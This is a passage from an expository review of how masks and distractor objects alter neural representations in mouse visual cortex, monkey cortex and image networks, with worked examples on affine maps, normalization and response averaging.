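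Linear maps can still be useful for studying distractors. Their flexibility is a drawback when the aim is to detect any difference at all, but it helps when testing whether a complicated-looking change reduces to an affine one. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that their test assumes that networks of the same family should be similar, which may not be true.

No measure seems best in general. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) tested new measures against 24 existing ones on a benchmark called ReSi, which covers 14 network designs and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Some of the benchmark's tests check whether differences between representations predict differences in the networks' accuracy or outputs. The paper describes performance as very dependent on the task. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that a rise in one similarity score does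 not imply agreement in every aspect of the geometry. These evaluations compare different networks, whereas a distractor study compares one network with itself, so their rankings are at best a rough guide. A more direct check is to apply a known shift, rotation or scatter to the clean activations and see which of the chosen measures respond.

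## Why do single units and populations give different accounts of a mask?

The affine description of masking comes from an experiment on mouse visual cortex, not an artificial network. When Ringach laid one striped pattern over another, individual cells responded in at least five different ways, but an affine map seemed to account for the change in each population as a whole. These two accounts of the same recordings differ because each cell shows the population's change along only one axis of the activity space, and a simple change can look very different on different axes.

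### The experiment and its individual cells

Ringach recorded 3,920 cells in the primary visual cortex (V1, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes) of five mice. He estimated the cells' firing from changes in their fluorescence under a microscope. The cells came from 30 patches of cortex, with a median of 111 cells per patch, and he treated each patch as a separate population.

The target was a grating, a pattern of parallel light and dark stripes, which turned through 180 degrees every 10 seconds. After 90 cycles, Ringach added a fixed vertical grating as a mask and ran the rotation again. Averaging each cell's responses over cycles gave two tuning curves, one without the mask and one with it, showing the cell's response to each orientation of the rotating grating.

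The design has two weaknesses. The masked block always came second, so any slow drift in the recordings would look like an effect of the mask. The mask also added contrast. When the rotating grating was vertical, the masked stimulus was a vertical grating at about twice the contrast. The experiment had no neutral control to separate the effect of the mask's orientation from the effect of showing more pattern.

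Some cells with clear tuning stopped responding when the mask appeared. Others kept the shape of their tuning curve but responded less at every orientation. Some hardly changed, and some responded more. Most surprisingly, some cells that responded weakly or not at all to the rotating grating fired vigorously once the mask covered it.

The ratio of masked to unmasked response had a distribution with a single peak, so these were not separate types of cell. Ringach called the tenth of cells with the lowest ratios "grating cells" and the tenth with the highest "plaid cells" (a plaid is two gratings laid across each other). Grating cells mostly responded best to horizontal stripes, at right angles to the mask, and the mask weakened their responses by about a third without changing their tuning. Plaid cells responded weakly to single gratings, and best to vertical ones. With the mask present, they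 responded strongly, and best when the rotating grating was horizontal.

Other recordings show similar variety. *Model-based analysis of pattern motion processing in mouse primary visual cortex* (2015) found that most responding cells in anaesthetised mice reacted strongly to both gratings and plaids, while others reacted only to gratings or only to plaids. *Specific excitatory connectivity for feature integration in mouse primary visual cortex* (2017) found that plaids mostly enhanced responses.

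### What divisive normalization predicts

The standard account of masking in a single neuron is divisive normalization. A simplified version is

response = drive / (σ + pool)

The drive is how strongly the stimulus excites the cell, the pool is the combined activity of many other cells, and σ is a constant that sets how active the pool must be to reduce the response much. A mask that doesn't excite the cell can still excite the pool. If the drive, σ and the pool are all 10, the response is 0.5. A mask that adds another 10 to the pool lowers it to 0.33. If the pool is equally active at all orientations, the mask multiplies the whole tuning curve by two thirds without changing its shape, which is roughly what happened in the grating cells.

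If all cells had the same σ and the same pool, a mask would multiply every activation by the same factor, which would shorten each activation vector without changing its direction. But cells in V1 differ in both respects. Suppose a second cell also has a drive of 10, but its σ is 100. The mask lowers its response only from 0.091 to 0.083, so the activation vector of the pair turns by about 4 degrees towards the second cell's axis. To predict where the population's points go, we therefore need to know the constants and pools of all the cells, as well as that each cell obeys normalization.

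Plaid cells are harder to explain this way, because dividing a drive close to zero gives a response close to zero. Ringach suggests, but did not test, that cells tuned to oblique orientations may normally inhibit the plaid cells, and that the mask releases them from this inhibition.

### The population's loop

As the grating turns, the population's activation vector moves through a space with one dimension per cell. The grating looks the same after turning 180 degrees, so the vector traces a closed loop. Ringach compared the loops traced with and without the mask.

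The analysis used only the directions of the activation vectors, not their lengths. Walking made the mice's cells respond more strongly, so much of the variation from cycle to cycle was in the length of the vector. The main direction of variation accounted for 10 to 50 percent of the variance and lay close to the direction of the activation vector. Orientation mostly changed the vector's direction, so a decoder that ignored length would lose little information about orientation and avoid most of this noise.

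| Measurement | Mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Length of the masked loop relative to the clean one | 0.84 ± 0.05 |
| Shift of the loop's mean, relative to the loop's average radius | 0.71 ± 0.15 |
| Angle between the masked responses and the plane that a linear mixture predicts | more than 30° |

Ringach computed the first figure after scaling every activation vector to length 1. The faster the vector's direction changes as the grating turns, the easier it is to distinguish neighbouring orientations, so the length of the loop reflects how distinguishable neighbouring orientations are, summed over all orientations. It doesn't measure how easily very different stimuli are confused. Kriegeskorte and Wei illustrate this by folding a curve back on itself without changing its length. Neighbouring stimuli remain as distinct as before, but stimuli on opposite sides of the fold become confusable.

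The last row shows a test of the common hypothesis that the response to a plaid, two overlaid gratings, is a weighted sum of the responses to each grating alone. Any such sum lies in the plane that contains the origin and the two separate responses. The masked responses were more than 30 degrees away from that plane, and noise would produce an angle that large with a probability below 0.00012. Plaid cells help explain the result, because any weighted sum would be zero for a cell that is silent for each grating alone.

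Some research on cats does use a linear mixture. *The Nature of Shared Cortical Variability* uses data from recording sites tuned to orientation, and fits the response to a plaid as the sum of two bell-shaped curves, one for each grating, plus a constant. Ringach suspects that an earlier study found a linear mixture adequate because it, too, analysed only well-tuned cells, which would leave out many plaid cells. He included every cell his imaging could pick out. The species may also matter, since a larger proportion of cells in mouse V1 than in monkey V1 respond to the overall pattern of a plaid.

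### Why a shift within a plane fails

Ringach also measured discrimination thresholds, the smallest differences in orientation that a population could distinguish with a fixed reliability. The mask raised the thresholds around its own vertical orientation and left those around horizontal unchanged.

He then decoded orientation from the masked responses with a decoder that used only the clean loop as its reference. The decoder averaged all orientations, giving more weight to those whose clean vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the masked vector. The estimates were biased towards the mask's orientation except when the grating was horizontal.

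He first tried to explain both results with a two-dimensional model that other researchers had developed for visual adaptation. In this model, the clean loop is a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The mask shrinks the circle to radius r and shifts it by s towards the point that represents the mask's orientation. If φ is twice the angle between the grating and the mask (twice, because orientations repeat every 180 degrees), the masked point is (s + r cos φ, r sin φ). The direction of the activation vector then changes at the rate

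speed = r(r + s cos φ) / (r² + s² + 2rs cos φ)

and the threshold is proportional to 1/speed. Only the ratio of s to r matters, so we can set r to 1. With s = 0.2, the speed is 0.83 at the mask's orientation and 1.25 at right angles to it, so the threshold rises by 20 percent at the first and falls by 20 percent at the second. The shift moves one side of the circle away from the origin, where equal steps along the circle cover smaller angles, and brings the other side closer.

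The model explains the bias and the higher thresholds near the mask. However, a loop that goes once around the origin in a plane always covers 360 degrees in total, so worse discrimination at some orientations requires better discrimination at others. Ringach found no such improvement. For the same reason, the model predicts a length ratio of exactly 1 instead of 0.84. It also keeps every masked response in the plane of the clean ones, but the plaid cells and the 30-degree angle show that some leave it.

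These difficulties disappear if the mask moves the circle into a third dimension. Suppose the mask shifts the circle 0.2 towards the mask's orientation, as before, and also lifts it 0.6 out of the plane.

| | Shift within the plane | Shift and lift | Mouse V1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold near the mask's orientation | × 1.2 | × 1.34 | higher |
| Threshold at right angles to the mask | × 0.8 | × 1.0 | unchanged |
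| Relative length of the loop | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Angle from the linear-mixture plane | 0° | 27–37° | more than 30° |
| A grating 45° from the mask is decoded as | 39° | 39° | closer to the mask |

The lift moves the whole circle away from the origin, which raises all the thresholds. This cancels the improvement the shift would have caused at right angles to the mask. The bias remains because the shifted vectors are still tilted towards the mask and the decoder doesn't correct for this tilt.

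This invented example is cruder than real data, where firing rates can't be negative and so a loop can't circle the origin. But it shows that a shift alone, without shrinkage or rotation, can produce a length ratio near 0.84. Ringach's figure is therefore weak evidence that the distances between the raw responses became smaller. His own three-dimensional example combined a shift, a rotation and a change of scale, and it also reproduced the length ratio and the pattern of thresholds and biases.

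The measured thresholds and biases also seemed to fit a theory of efficient coding, in which the bias is proportional to the slope of the squared threshold. The threshold peaks at the mask's orientation, so the bias should be zero there and largest on either side, where the threshold changes fastest. Ringach found this pattern in his data, although he had not designed the experiment to test the theory.

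### How strong is the evidence for an affine map?

To fit the map, Ringach reduced each population's activity to five dimensions with multidimensional scaling, which places points in a smaller space while preserving their distances as well as possible. Adding more dimensions barely improved the match. He then found the affine map that best turned the clean loop into the masked one. In all experiments, the correlation between distances in the fitted loop and distances in the measured masked loop was above 0.92. Using the first five principal components instead gave similar results.

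An affine map in five dimensions has 30 free parameters, 25 in the matrix and five in the shift. Ringach sampled each loop at 155 orientations, which gives 775 coordinates to predict. These coordinates are far from independent, because the loops are smooth and neighbouring samples are only about 1.2 degrees apart, so they constrain the map less than 775 independent values would.

Each coordinate of a smooth loop can be written as a constant plus a series of waves, the first completing one cycle per loop, the second two, and so on. A constant and two waves take five numbers, so a five-dimensional loop with only these terms takes 25, fewer than the map's 30 parameters. If the clean loop contains the same waves in enough independent combinations, some affine map will reproduce the masked loop perfectly, whatever the mask did. Real loops also contain faster waves, so this is an extreme case,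 but a good fit to one smooth loop is still much less impressive than a good fit to 775 independent coordinates would be.

Ringach fitted the map to the averaged loops and scored it on the same loops, and his Methods describe no test on held-out data. Holding out single orientations would not have helped much, because their neighbours nearly determine them. A stricter test would leave out a wide range of orientations. Ringach used only a vertical mask, so another stricter test would be to check whether a map that depends in some simple way on the mask's orientation could predict the effect of a new mask.

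The correlation is also a lenient score, because it doesn't change if the fitted loop is in the wrong place or has the wrong overall size. The clean and masked loops had similar shapes, so distances within the clean loop might already have correlated well with those within the masked one before any map was fitted. Without that baseline, it is hard to know how much of the 0.92 is due to the map. Ringach also doesn't report the thresholds and biases that his fitted five-dimensional maps would predict. He shows only that a three-dimensional map can produce the right pattern.

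The evidence against the two simpler models is stronger than the evidence for the affine model, because it rests on measured angles, lengths and thresholds rather than on how well a flexible model fits the data. The experiment makes an affine map a plausible summary of what this mask did in mouse V1, but it doesn't show that masks in general act affinely. Kriegeskorte and Wei cite the finding in their review without these reservations.

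### How one map produces many kinds of unit

If the affine description is right, the variety among the cells is no mystery. For unit i, the rule y = Ax + b becomes

yᵢ = Aᵢ₁x₁ + Aᵢ₂x₂ + … + Aᵢₙxₙ + bᵢ

So the masked activation of one unit can depend on the clean activations of all the others, and each unit has its own weights. Suppose that unit 1 responds to horizontal gratings, unit 2 to vertical ones and unit 3 to neither, and that a vertical mask has this effect:

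| Unit | Activation with the mask | Single-unit description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 × clean activation of unit 1 | suppressed by 40 percent |
| 2 | same as its clean activation | unaffected |
| 3 | 0.8 × clean activation of unit 1 | silent before, now responds to horizontal gratings |

The mask moves the response to a horizontal grating from (1, 0, 0) to (0.6, 0, 0.8) and leaves the response to a vertical one at (0, 1, 0). The distance between the two responses stays at 1.41, and all other distances are preserved too, because the whole change is a 53-degree rotation around the axis of unit 2. If we examined each unit separately, we would seem to need three explanations, including one for a unit that appears to have acquired a new preference. Ringach's masked loops also seemed to have rotated, around an axis close to the point for the mask itself.

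More generally, the tuning of all the units determines the geometry, but many different tunings give the same geometry, as with the "cat unit" and "car unit". A rotation preserves the geometry but replaces each tuning curve with a weighted sum of the old ones, which may look nothing like any of them. Kriegeskorte and Wei demonstrate this with regular, bell-shaped tuning curves for orientation. After a rotation and a shift, the curves look quite different, but the dissimilarity matrix is the same.

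The number of possible tunings is enormous. For a population of 111 cells, the median in Ringach's experiment, a rotation and a shift together have 6,216 free parameters. (Many of the resulting tunings would require negative firing rates, so a real population has fewer options, but artificial units often can have negative activations.)

The same ambiguity applies to changes in geometry. If a distractor halves every distance in a layer, all the units may have halved their activations. Or, if every unit contributes equally to the squared distances, three quarters of the units may have dropped to zero while the rest stayed the same. The distances would be identical in both cases, although the two cases would suggest very different mechanisms.

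The single-unit account is also incomplete in practice, because researchers rarely report every tuning curve. They report summaries, such as the proportion of suppressed units or the distribution of preferred orientations, which do not determine the geometry. Two populations can have the same preferred orientations but differ in how broadly their cells are tuned. Kriegeskorte and Wei explain that with narrow tuning, gratings 30 degrees apart may already activate entirely different cells, so their activity patterns are as far apart as those for gratings 90 degrees apart. With broad tuning, the patterns for gratings 30 degrees apart are much closer together.

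### What single cells explain in monkey cortex

*Spatial contextual effects in primary visual cortex limit feature representation under crowding* (Henry and Kohn, 2020) makes a good case for studying units individually. Henry and Kohn recorded populations of tens of V1 cells in six anaesthetised macaques that viewed a small grating, either alone or surrounded by eight flankers. They trained a linear decoder to distinguish slightly different orientations of the central grating. Across 18 populations, flankers raised the decoder's threshold by an average of 8 percent, even when they retrained it on responses to gratings with flankers. The threshold rose by 21 percent when they kept the decoder trained on isolated gratings. They tested both decoders on held-out trials.

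The flankers slightly increased the tendency of cells to fluctuate together. To test whether this caused the loss, Henry and Kohn shuffled the trials separately for each cell, which broke up the shared fluctuations. The threshold still rose by 7 percent, so they concluded that most of the loss came from changes in individual cells.

Those changes took two main forms. Where flankers strongly suppressed a cell, dividing its tuning curve by a constant nearly always described the change better than subtracting one. Where flankers increased a cell's response, adding a constant was always the better description. Both changes make the cell less informative. For a neuron whose firing has a variance equal to its mean, as in a Poisson process, the information about small changes in orientation is

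information = (slope of the tuning curve)² / firing rate

A cell with a slope of 2 and a rate of 10 has an information value of 0.4. Dividing its responses by two gives a slope of 1 and a rate of 5, so the value falls to 0.2. Adding 10 to every response leaves the slope at 2 but doubles the rate, and the value also falls to 0.2.

Distances between average responses would show only the first of these losses. Adding a constant shifts all the points by the same amount, so the distances stay the same while the noise grows. Kriegeskorte and Wei point out that geometry predicts what a decoder can recover only if the noise is equal in all directions and for all stimuli. For Poisson noise, they recommend taking the square root of each response before computing distances, which makes the noise roughly constant. With that correction, the distances shrink in both cases, but they still don't show whether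 the cells divided or added.

Most trained artificial networks give identical activations every time they process the same input, so an added constant does not bring extra noise. Henry and Kohn's argument that division and addition point to different mechanisms, and that individual units are where researchers can tell them apart, does still apply to these networks.

### Unit and population codes in a face-recognition network

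*Closing the gap between single-unit and neural population codes* (Parde, Colón and colleagues, 2021) also compared unit and population codes, but in an artificial network trained to recognise faces from 5.7 million images of about 58,000 people. The network summarises each face in a layer of 512 units. The researchers tested it on 22,248 new images of 3,531 people, without distractors, and examined how much the units reveal about identity, gender and viewpoint, singly and together.

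To test identity, they kept a random handful of units and compared pairs of images by the cosine of the angle between their activation vectors. Their score is the probability that two images of one person are more similar than two images of different people, so guessing gives 0.5. The score was close to 1.0 with all 512 units, 0.80 with four and 0.72 with two. Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) report 0.95 for 16 units in a preprint of the same work, *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*.

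| | Identity | Gender | Viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of a unit's variance explained | 69.1% | 0.45% | 0.20% |
| Units with a statistically significant effect | 100% | 71.5% | 54.7% |
| Result with all 512 units | score near 1.0 | 91.1% correct | error of 7.35° |
| Result with fewer units | 0.72 with two | declines gradually | chance at 32 |

The 69.1 percent somewhat overstates how much identity explains. With 3,531 people and only about six images of each, sorting the images by person would explain about 16 percent of the variance even in a unit that responded at random. The measured figure is still far higher than that, and this holds for every unit. The units were also nearly uncorrelated, so they carried different information about identity.

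Parde and colleagues conclude that these results count against single-unit analysis, even though any unit is informative and a few chosen at random identify faces well. Someone recording from one unit at a time would label each one an identity unit and would probably conclude that the layer had discarded viewpoint, but all the units together predict viewpoint to within about 7 degrees. They also compared each unit's axis with the layer's principal components. Identity information was mainly in the first 150 components, gender mostly between 150 and 200, and viewpoint beyond 200. Each unit's axis was about equally aligned with the components for all three, so no unit was specialised for one of them.

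Other evidence suggests that particular units play a larger role. In *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) identified a subset of units in a face-recognition network that were selective for particular identities. These units also distinguished faces that were new to the network, and manipulating the network indicated that they were important for recognition. These findings are compatible with Parde and colleagues' results, because some units can matter more than others even when all of them carry information.

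If a distractor silenced a random 97 percent of the units in Parde and colleagues' layer and left the rest unchanged, the network could still match faces fairly well but could no longer estimate viewpoint. Distances between activation vectors might not reveal this loss. Viewpoint explains so little of the variance that a distractor could erase it entirely and barely change the dissimilarity matrix, even though a decoder trained to estimate viewpoint would fail.

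## What does a second object do to an image network's activations?

In mouse cortex, the affine description of a mask's effect came from fitting a map to recordings. We know every weight in an artificial network, so we can derive how a second object changes the first layer's activations, then ask how much of that simple change remains in later layers.

### One layer: a common shift, then a rectifier

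Most of the networks discussed below are convolutional. Each unit in a convolutional layer takes its input from a small patch of the layer below, and units at different positions share the same weights. Let x be the pixel values of a picture of the target, and let d be the change in those values when the distractor appears. The layer first computes z = Wx + c, where W holds the weights and c holds a constant for each unit, called its bias. With the distractor present, the result is

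W(x + d) + c = z + Wd

The distractor adds the term Wd, which does not depend on the target, so its only effect before the nonlinearity is to shift every target's activations by the same vector.

This argument holds only if d is the same for every target, as it is when the distractor lands on a blank background. Pasting a picture over part of a photograph replaces pixels that differ between photographs, so d varies too. Blending the target and distractor half and half turns z into ½z plus a fixed vector, which shrinks z and shifts it.

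The layer then applies its nonlinearity, usually a rectifier, which replaces negative values with zero. Suppose a layer has three units and no biases. Before rectification, the target alone gives (2, −1, 0.5) and the distractor alone gives (−1, 3, 0.5).

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone, rectified | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Distractor alone, rectified | 0 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Both together, rectified | 1 | 2 | 1 |
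| Sum of the separate responses | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Average of the separate responses | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The response to both objects together is neither the sum nor the average of the responses to each alone. Adding the distractor to the target halves the activation of unit 1, activates unit 2, which was silent, and doubles the activation of unit 3. All three changes come from adding (−1, 3, 0.5) before the rectifier, though a single-unit analysis would list them as three different effects.

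The rectifier also makes the displacement depend on the target. The next table shows one unit's response to four targets, first with a distractor that subtracts 1 from the unit's input and then with one that adds 3.

| Target's value before the rectifier | Clean activation | Activation after −1 | Displacement | Activation after +3 | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 5 | +3 |
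| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 3.5 | +3 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

The last two targets both have a clean activation of 0, but adding the second distractor changes their activations to 2 and 1. A rule that uses only this unit's clean activation can't predict that difference. An affine map over the whole layer could, if other units' clean activations differ between the two targets.

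A rectifier can shrink the change a distractor causes in a unit's activation, possibly to zero, but it can't reverse the direction of that change. So if a distractor shifts a first-layer unit's input by the same amount for every target, it can't excite the unit for one target and suppress it for another. This can happen in the second layer. Suppose a second-layer unit subtracts the activation of unit B from that of unit A, and a distractor adds 1 to the input of both. If the target strongly activates A and leaves B's input far below zero, the distractor raises the difference by 1. If the target does the opposite, the distractor lowers it by 1.

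*Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) selects parts of photographs by looking for reversals of this kind. It divides each photograph into 49 squares and hides some of them behind a uniform colour. Among the squares outside the main object, it selects those that can either raise or lower the network's logit, or raw score, for the correct class, depending on which other squares are visible. It makes separate selections for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and passes information between them by attention. A distractor that always shifted the score by the same amount would not be selected. Because the method looks only for reversals, its results don't show how common they are.

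### When the change stays affine in deeper layers

The common shift is still the same for every target after a rectifier if each unit is either active for all targets, with and without the distractor, or inactive throughout. The rectifier only sets the shift's components to zero at the inactive units. The next layer's weights transform the shift identically for every target, so it remains common through any number of layers that meet this condition.

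A weaker condition allows the distractor to switch units on or off, as long as it switches the same ones for every target. The change is then affine but more than a shift. For example, suppose two units receive the values u and −u, where u differs between targets but always lies between 1 and 2. A distractor subtracts 3 from the first value and adds 3 to the second.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
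| Clean activation | u | 0 |
| Activation with the distractor | 0 | 3 − u |

The points have moved from the axis of unit 1 to the axis of unit 2, but the distances between them are unchanged. A decoder can now recover u perfectly from unit 2 but gets no information about it from unit 1. A fixed shift followed by a rectifier can therefore rotate a representation into different units.

An affine map can fit only if the clean activations contain the information that appears in the distracted ones. If unit 2 had started responding to a property of the target that no clean unit responded to, no map, affine or otherwise, could have predicted its new activation from the clean layer.

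Different targets will usually switch different units. The network then applies different affine maps to different groups of targets, so no single map is exact for all of them. A single map could still be a good approximation if the distractor is weak and few units switch. Each additional layer has its own thresholds, so we should expect the approximation to get worse with depth, although training could in principle counteract this.

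Max pooling, which many convolutional networks use to summarise neighbouring positions, can destroy information about the target because it outputs only the largest of its inputs. If the distractor gives 3 and the targets give 1, 2 or 2.5, the output is 3 for every target. Average pooling is linear, so a shift that is the same for every target before pooling is still the same for every target afterwards.

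Vision transformers depart from the affine description in two other ways. First, attention computes a weighted average of information from all the patches. The weights sum to 1, so any weight on the distractor's patches leaves less for the target's. The weights depend on what the patches contain, so this reduction can differ from target to target. Second, transformers rescale their activation vectors between operations, dividing each by a measure of its own spread, so a large contribution from the distractor shrinks the target's contribution.

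### Do responses to two objects average?

The most common test of a second object's effect comes from research on monkeys. In the inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late stage of visual processing, a neuron's response to two unrelated objects is typically close to the average of its responses to each object alone.

Averaging is an affine change. If a target alone gives the activation vector p and the distractor alone gives q, averaging moves the target from p to ½p + ½q. This halves the distance between any two targets and shifts all the points by ½q. If the layer instead added the responses, each target would move from p to p + q, which is only a shift. In either case, a decoder trained on single objects would need at most a new threshold.

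Tripp (2016), in *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex*, looked for averaging in VGG-16 and in AlexNet, an older and shallower image classifier. He showed the networks four pictures at an upper position, four others at a lower position, and all 16 combinations. In the second-last layer of AlexNet, responses to pairs were widely spread and typically fell between the average and the sum of the responses to the single pictures, whereas in monkeys they cluster around the average. The mean response to pairs was also between the average and the sum in each of the last three layers of both networks.

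In one rectified layer without biases, a unit's response to two objects can't exceed the sum of its responses to each alone, because positive and negative inputs partly cancel before the rectifier. But it can easily fall below the average. If the target contributes 2 to a unit's input and the distractor contributes −2, the joint response is 0, while the separate responses, 2 and 0, average 1. We might therefore expect the spread that Tripp found from ordinary rectified units, with no special mechanism for averaging.

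In *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021) plotted units' responses to several objects together against the sum of their responses to the same objects alone, and measured the slope. Averaging predicts a slope of 0.5 for pairs and 0.33 for triplets, while adding predicts 1 for both. They included only units that responded to objects at all the positions, since a unit that responds to just one of the objects can't be used to measure how responses combine. In a late layer of trained VGG-16, the slopes were 0.60 for pairs and 0.42 for triplets. Slopes in the later layers fell almost steadily with depth, towards the values found in monkeys.

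An untrained copy of the network gave a slope of exactly 0.5 for pairs, the value expected from averaging, but only because it hardly distinguished between objects. Its units responded almost identically to every picture, with an average correlation of 0.98 between the activation vectors of any two. If object A, object B and the pair all produce a response of 4, the pair's response is half the sum of the other two, even though the network hasn't averaged anything.

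A milder version of this problem could affect trained networks. Suppose that a unit has an activation of 4 for the empty background and each object adds 1. The unit's response is then 5 to either object alone and 6 to both together, which is 0.6 of the sum of the separate responses. This is close to the 0.5 that averaging would give, even though the objects' effects add exactly. A regression that pools units with different background responses can have the same bias. Subtracting each unit's response to the empty background would remove it.

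Even without a background response, a slope near 0.5 doesn't show that individual units average their responses to the two objects. In the three-unit example above, the sums of the separate responses are 2, 3 and 1, and the joint responses are 1, 2 and 1. The best-fitting line through these three points has a slope of exactly 0.5, but only unit 1's joint response equals the average. Unit 3's equals the full sum, and unit 2's is between the two.

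Mocz, Jeong and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple visual objects are represented differently in the human brain*, found this mismatch in real networks. They compared five convolutional networks with brain scans of ten people who viewed bicycles, couches, guitars and shoes, alone or in pairs. The scans covered the lateral occipital cortex (LO), a human counterpart of monkey IT. Each scan divides the cortex into voxels, small volumes that each contain a very large number of neurons.

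| System | Slope for pairs | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey IT, single neurons | about 0.55 | Earlier recordings cited by Mocz and colleagues |
| Human LO, the 75 most reliable voxels per person | 0.57 | Mocz and colleagues |
| VGG-16, a late layer | 0.60 | Jacob and colleagues |
| VGG-16 before training | 0.50 | Jacob and colleagues |
| GoogLeNet, a late pooling layer | 0.53 | Mocz and colleagues |
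| ResNet-50, final layer | 0.58 | Mocz and colleagues |
| AlexNet, first fully connected layer | 0.66 | Mocz and colleagues |

In 8 of the 15 network layers that Mocz and colleagues examined, the overall slope did not differ significantly from the slope in LO. But when they calculated a slope for each unit, only 5 to 35 percent of units, depending on the layer, had a slope between 0.45 and 0.55, compared with about 75 percent of voxels. GoogLeNet's pooling layer had one of the slopes closest to the monkey value, but unlike the voxels and the monkey neurons, its units did not form a bell-shaped cloud around the line.

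The comparison with voxels exaggerates the difference somewhat. A voxel combines so many neurons that its slope would be near the overall average even if individual neurons varied as much as network units do. The monkey recordings are a fairer comparison because they measure single neurons, and their slopes do cluster around the average.

Mocz and colleagues also tested averaging across the whole population. For each pair of objects, they correlated a layer's activation vector for the pair with the average of its vectors for each object alone. The correlation was above 0.8 in every layer, but after correction for noise in the scans, it was as high as in LO only in the last layer of ResNet-50. Giving the two objects equal weight predicted the pair best. Restricting the analysis to units with slopes near 0.5 improved the prediction in 10 of the 14 layers that had fallen short, but brought only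 three of them to the brain's level. A version of ResNet-50 whose training emphasised shape over texture came closer to the brain in its slopes but not in its population responses.

They conclude that convolutional networks distort an object's representation when another object is present. The data do show that exact averaging fails, but a correlation can't distinguish averaging from adding, because the sum is twice the average and gives the same correlation. A correlation of 0.8 is also hard to judge without knowing how well the average of two *unrelated* objects would predict the same pair. In the untrained VGG-16, where all pictures produce nearly the same vector, that baseline would be close to 1.

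*Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks* (Rajesh, Jacob and Arun, 2024) reports the widest test so far. It applied the slope test for pairs and triplets, along with 13 tests of other visual effects, to 32 networks, including vision transformers. The networks differed in design, training pictures and training method, and some had learned from faces or scenes, or without labels. The paper reports "object normalization" in all 32 networks, but it counts an effect as present whenever the score is positive. A network that added responses would also pass, because its slope would be 1. The result therefore shows that responses to several objects tend to increase with responses to the separate objects, which is much weaker than showing that the networks average them.

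### The missing affine fit

No published study seems to have fitted one affine map from clean to distracted activations in an artificial image network and tested it on new targets. The tests of averaging come closest, but they only allow maps in which every unit has the same slope and no unit's distracted activation depends on another unit's clean activation. The failure of averaging is therefore not evidence against affine maps in general. In the example where the distractor moves u from unit 1 to unit 2, averaging fails badly even though an affine map is exact.

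*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) uses a similar model, in which the activation vector at each image patch is a weighted sum of concept directions, plus a weighted sum of "distractor" directions, plus a constant vector. If a second object changed only the distractor weights, and changed them equally for every target, the result would be a common shift. But the paper assumes this additive structure to find the concepts, and its distractors are directions in activation space rather than objects in a picture.

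The experiment would be easier in a network than in a mouse, since researchers could place the same distractor beside thousands of targets and record every unit without noise. They would still need many targets or a reduced set of dimensions, because the layer before ResNet-50's classifier has 2,048 units. Counting the units that switch on or off for only some targets would also help show where a poor fit comes from.

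### What pasted pictures do to the distances

Opiełka, Loke and Scholte (2024), in *Saliency Suppressed, Semantics Surfaced*, studied distractors in ordinary photographs instead of isolated objects. They pasted a smaller picture into each of 1,150 photographs. It covered 10 percent of the area and touched the edge, where it was less likely to hide something important. Each photograph appeared once without a distractor and once with each of four types of distractor.

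| Distractor | Stands out visually | Differs in meaning from the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Control | no | no |
| Salient | yes | no |
| Semantic | no | yes |
| Salient and semantic | yes | yes |

To decide whether a distractor stood out, they used a standard algorithm that maps how much each part of a picture differs from its surroundings in colour, brightness and orientation. They counted a distractor as salient if it changed this map more than 95 percent of randomly chosen distractors did, and as non-salient if it changed the map less than 95 percent of them did. To select distractors by meaning, they converted human-written captions of the photographs into vectors and chose from the most similar or least similar 1 percent of pairs. The control condition helps separate the effects of salience and meaning from the effect of pasting in any picture at all.

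They tested ResNets and vision transformers. Some had learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Others had learned through CLIP, which trains an image network and a text network together so that a picture and its caption receive similar vectors.

The score compares each layer with two reference dissimilarity matrices, one containing distances between the saliency maps of the original photographs and the other containing distances between their captions. Let ρ(clean) be the rank correlation between one of these references and the layer's cosine distances for the original photographs, and let ρ(distracted) be the same correlation when the photographs contain distractors. The score is

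change in agreement = |ρ(distracted) − ρ(clean)|

The reference stays the same in both cases, so a large change in agreement with the captions, for instance, means the distractors have altered how well distances in the layer reflect the meaning of the original photographs.

Among the ImageNet-trained networks, distractors that differed in both saliency and meaning changed the agreement with the captions more in ResNets than in transformers. In these ResNets, a distractor with a different meaning disturbed this agreement more when it was also salient, but in CLIP-trained ResNets, saliency did not increase the disturbance. Salient distractors also changed the agreement with the saliency maps more in ImageNet-trained ResNets than in CLIP-trained ones, especially in later layers. In transformers, however, CLIP training made the agreement with the captions more sensitive to distractors with a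 different meaning.

The CLIP models were trained on about 400 million pictures and the ImageNet models on 1.5 million, so their different responses to distractors might have come from the amount of data rather than the training method. To test this, Opiełka and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on 940 million pictures without CLIP. Salient distractors disturbed it much as they did the ImageNet-trained version, which suggests that the amount of data alone does not explain the difference.

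### What that score can miss

Because the score is an absolute value, it doesn't show the direction of the change. If the correlation with the captions starts at 0.20, a fall to 0.15 and a rise to 0.25 both give a score of 0.05. This is a particular problem for saliency, because early layers of CLIP-trained ResNets had negative correlations with the saliency maps before the distractor was added. The same score could mean that the distractor weakened that negative correlation or strengthened it.

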